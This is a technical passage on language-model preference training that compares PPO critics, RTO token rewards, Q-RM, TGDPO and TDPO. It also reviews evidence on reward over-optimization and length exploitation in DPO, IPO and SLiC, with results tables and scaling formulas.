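GRPO overtook PPO on language tasks only when PPO relied almost entirely on its critic, which is consistent with bootstrapping introducing bias. The evidence from terminal tasks is thin, with one training run per setting, and all the critics had access to information hidden from the policy. Once the two methods reach similar scores, GRPO needs less computation, so a critic is useful mainly when developers can use only small batches.

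### Log-ratios as token rewards

A critic predicts the reward and leaves it unchanged. Other methods put token-level estimates into the reward itself, and the policy then has a direct incentive to raise them. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, introduced Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which first trains a model with DPO and then runs PPO with the reward

β₁ log( π_DPO(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − β₂ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

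at every token. The first term is the DPO model's implied advantage, up to scale, and the second is the KL penalty. The last token also earns the score R(y) of an ordinary reward model.

Adding up the token rewards gives the policy that RTO would reach with perfect optimization:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) ( π_DPO(y) / π_ref(y) )^(β₁/β₂) exp( R(y)/β₂ ).

Without the reward model and with β₁ = β₂, the optimal policy is the DPO model. If β₁ is larger than β₂, the policy moves further in the direction that DPO took, as in emulated fine-tuning, and amplifies DPO's mistakes along with its improvements. New samples don't help, because the frozen DPO model scores them with the same errors. Zhong and colleagues note that the reward model's score keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short, which suggests that a policy trained on the log-ratios alone could exploit them by producing such answers.

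Zhong and colleagues also prove that a version of RTO learns efficiently from a fixed dataset. That version assumes a linear reward and subtracts a penalty from the estimate wherever the data is sparse. The practical algorithm uses log-ratios without the penalty, so the proof does not cover the errors a policy is most likely to exploit.

They tested RTO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives win rates in percent as judged by a language model, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The last three rows are variants of RTO.

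| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Token rewards paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Token rewards paid at the end of the answer | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Token rewards, with their sum subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The variant in the last row subtracts the sum of the log-ratios at the last token, so the answer's total reward is still the reward model's score and the log-ratios affect only when the policy receives credit. This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if the log-ratios are wrong. The variant did about as well as RTO, so most of the gain came from the timing of the rewards.

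Shaping also acts like a critic. If Φ(s) is β₁ times the log-ratio of the partial answer s, the shaped rewards from token t onwards add up to R − Φ(s_t), apart from the KL penalty. The DPO model therefore supplies a baseline before PPO's critic has learned anything. Moving the rewards to the end removed this baseline, and both scores fell. RTO also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. Shaping appears to be the safer way to use these values because it keeps most of the benefit without giving the policy a lasting incentive to choose overrated tokens.

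### Separate token scores

Chen and colleagues outperformed DPO log-ratios with Q-RM, a separate network that takes the text and one candidate token as input and outputs a score for that token. Q-RM only has to score tokens accurately, while a DPO model also has to generate good text.

Chen and colleagues show that the score is a linear function of the optimal Q-value. A Q-value predicts the final outcome, so using it as the reward at every token counts that outcome many times, and a policy could increase its total reward by writing longer answers if the scores are positive. The discount factor of 0.9 in their experiments limits this by capping the total at ten times the highest token score, even for an endless answer. Advantages avoid this problem because the advantages in an answer add up to the outcome, counted once, minus the starting value.

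### Token terms in the preference loss

TGDPO and TDPO both keep DPO's offline training and change its loss. *TGDPO* (2025) takes token rewards from a model that has already had preference training and uses them to guide DPO token by token. The result depends heavily on the source of the rewards. In one test, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.8% with token rewards from a DPO model and 26.9% with rewards from SimPO, a related method with no reference model. Errors in the rewards become part of the new training signal, and because TGDPO generates no new answers during training, nothing exposes them.

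TDPO has no token rewards. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that during DPO training the KL divergence grows much faster along rejected answers than along preferred ones. They start from the problem in which the policy adjusts only the next token and π_ref writes the rest, as in Controlled Decoding. The advantage of a token under π_ref is then

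β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β KL( π_ref ‖ π ),

where the second term is the divergence over the whole vocabulary at s. Summing over both answers and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss plus the difference between the two answers' summed divergences. In the final version, gradients flow only through the divergence on the rejected answer, so the extra term holds the model near π_ref there.

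With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue data, agreement with the preferred answers rose from 59.4% under DPO to 67.3% under TDPO, and the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of variety, rose from 3.2 to 4.9. Later comparisons were less favourable. *TGDPO* describes TDPO's results as very close to DPO's, and in tests by Zhong and colleagues, TDPO gained 2.7 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and nothing on Arena-Hard.

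The divergence in TDPO also only weakly penalizes overrated rare tokens. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a million to 1%, taking the difference evenly from the other tokens. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.01 nats, because π_ref rarely picks that token, while the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), would be 0.08 nats. TDPO's term mainly stops the model from abandoning ordinary continuations, which fits the gain in variety. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) describes two other variants, TIS-DPO and SparsePO, which instead give tokens different weights in the loss.

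### Over-optimization without a critic

DPO uses no critic, no reward model and no new samples, so it might seem to have nothing to over-optimize. The standard way to test for over-optimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked the gold score while optimizing a policy against a proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed

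R(d) = d (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). At 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

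For all three objectives, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Gao's formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results support the rise and fall more than the exact formula. A Gemma model showed the same pattern on dialogue data.

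A small β allowed more divergence. The loss depends on β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so for that product to reach 1, the gap has to be 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Stopping early therefore limits divergence, but choosing when to stop requires judging generated text, because neither the loss nor how accurately a model's log-ratios ranked the preference pairs predicted its win rate.

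The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the most robust to over-optimization, while the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences at the same β and over-optimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO and SLiC. IPO's loss, (x − 1)², rises again once the scaled gap x exceeds 1, whereas SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − x), stays flat beyond that point and DPO's keeps falling.

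Length explained part of the exploitation. The researchers regressed each answer's log-ratio on its length and found a closer relationship for smaller models and tighter KL budgets. They suggest that low-capacity models rely on simple features of the preferred answers. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse. Pythia summarizers trained with DPO also wrote longer summaries when decoded with wide beams, so decoding and training can exploit the same feature.

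### Why it happens

Rafailov and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that, as in the lecture example, preference data leaves much of the policy undetermined. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy scales the probabilities that π_ref gives these two answers by the same factor. If π_ref gives them equal probability, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them is optimal, but so is one that puts nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody rated.

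In another experiment, a small network was trained on a tree with three choices at each of three steps, using three example paths and a single preference. All three objectives moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them, and repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results. These effects appear even in this tiny problem, so they are not specific to large language models.

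In the other explanation, the logits are Q-values. The implied Q-value of a token then includes the soft value of the next state, which covers unseen tokens and, at a small β, favours overestimated ones. The researchers call this implicit bootstrapping. It resembles offline Q-learning, but DPO never computes a training target from the next state. The experiments also don't separate this mechanism from a lack of data, which is enough to explain the tree results.

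Later work found related failures of generalization, such as the misranked paraphrases that Razin and colleagues reported. More training on a model's own output doesn't reliably help either, since Berdoz and colleagues' models lost their gains in a second round of DPO.
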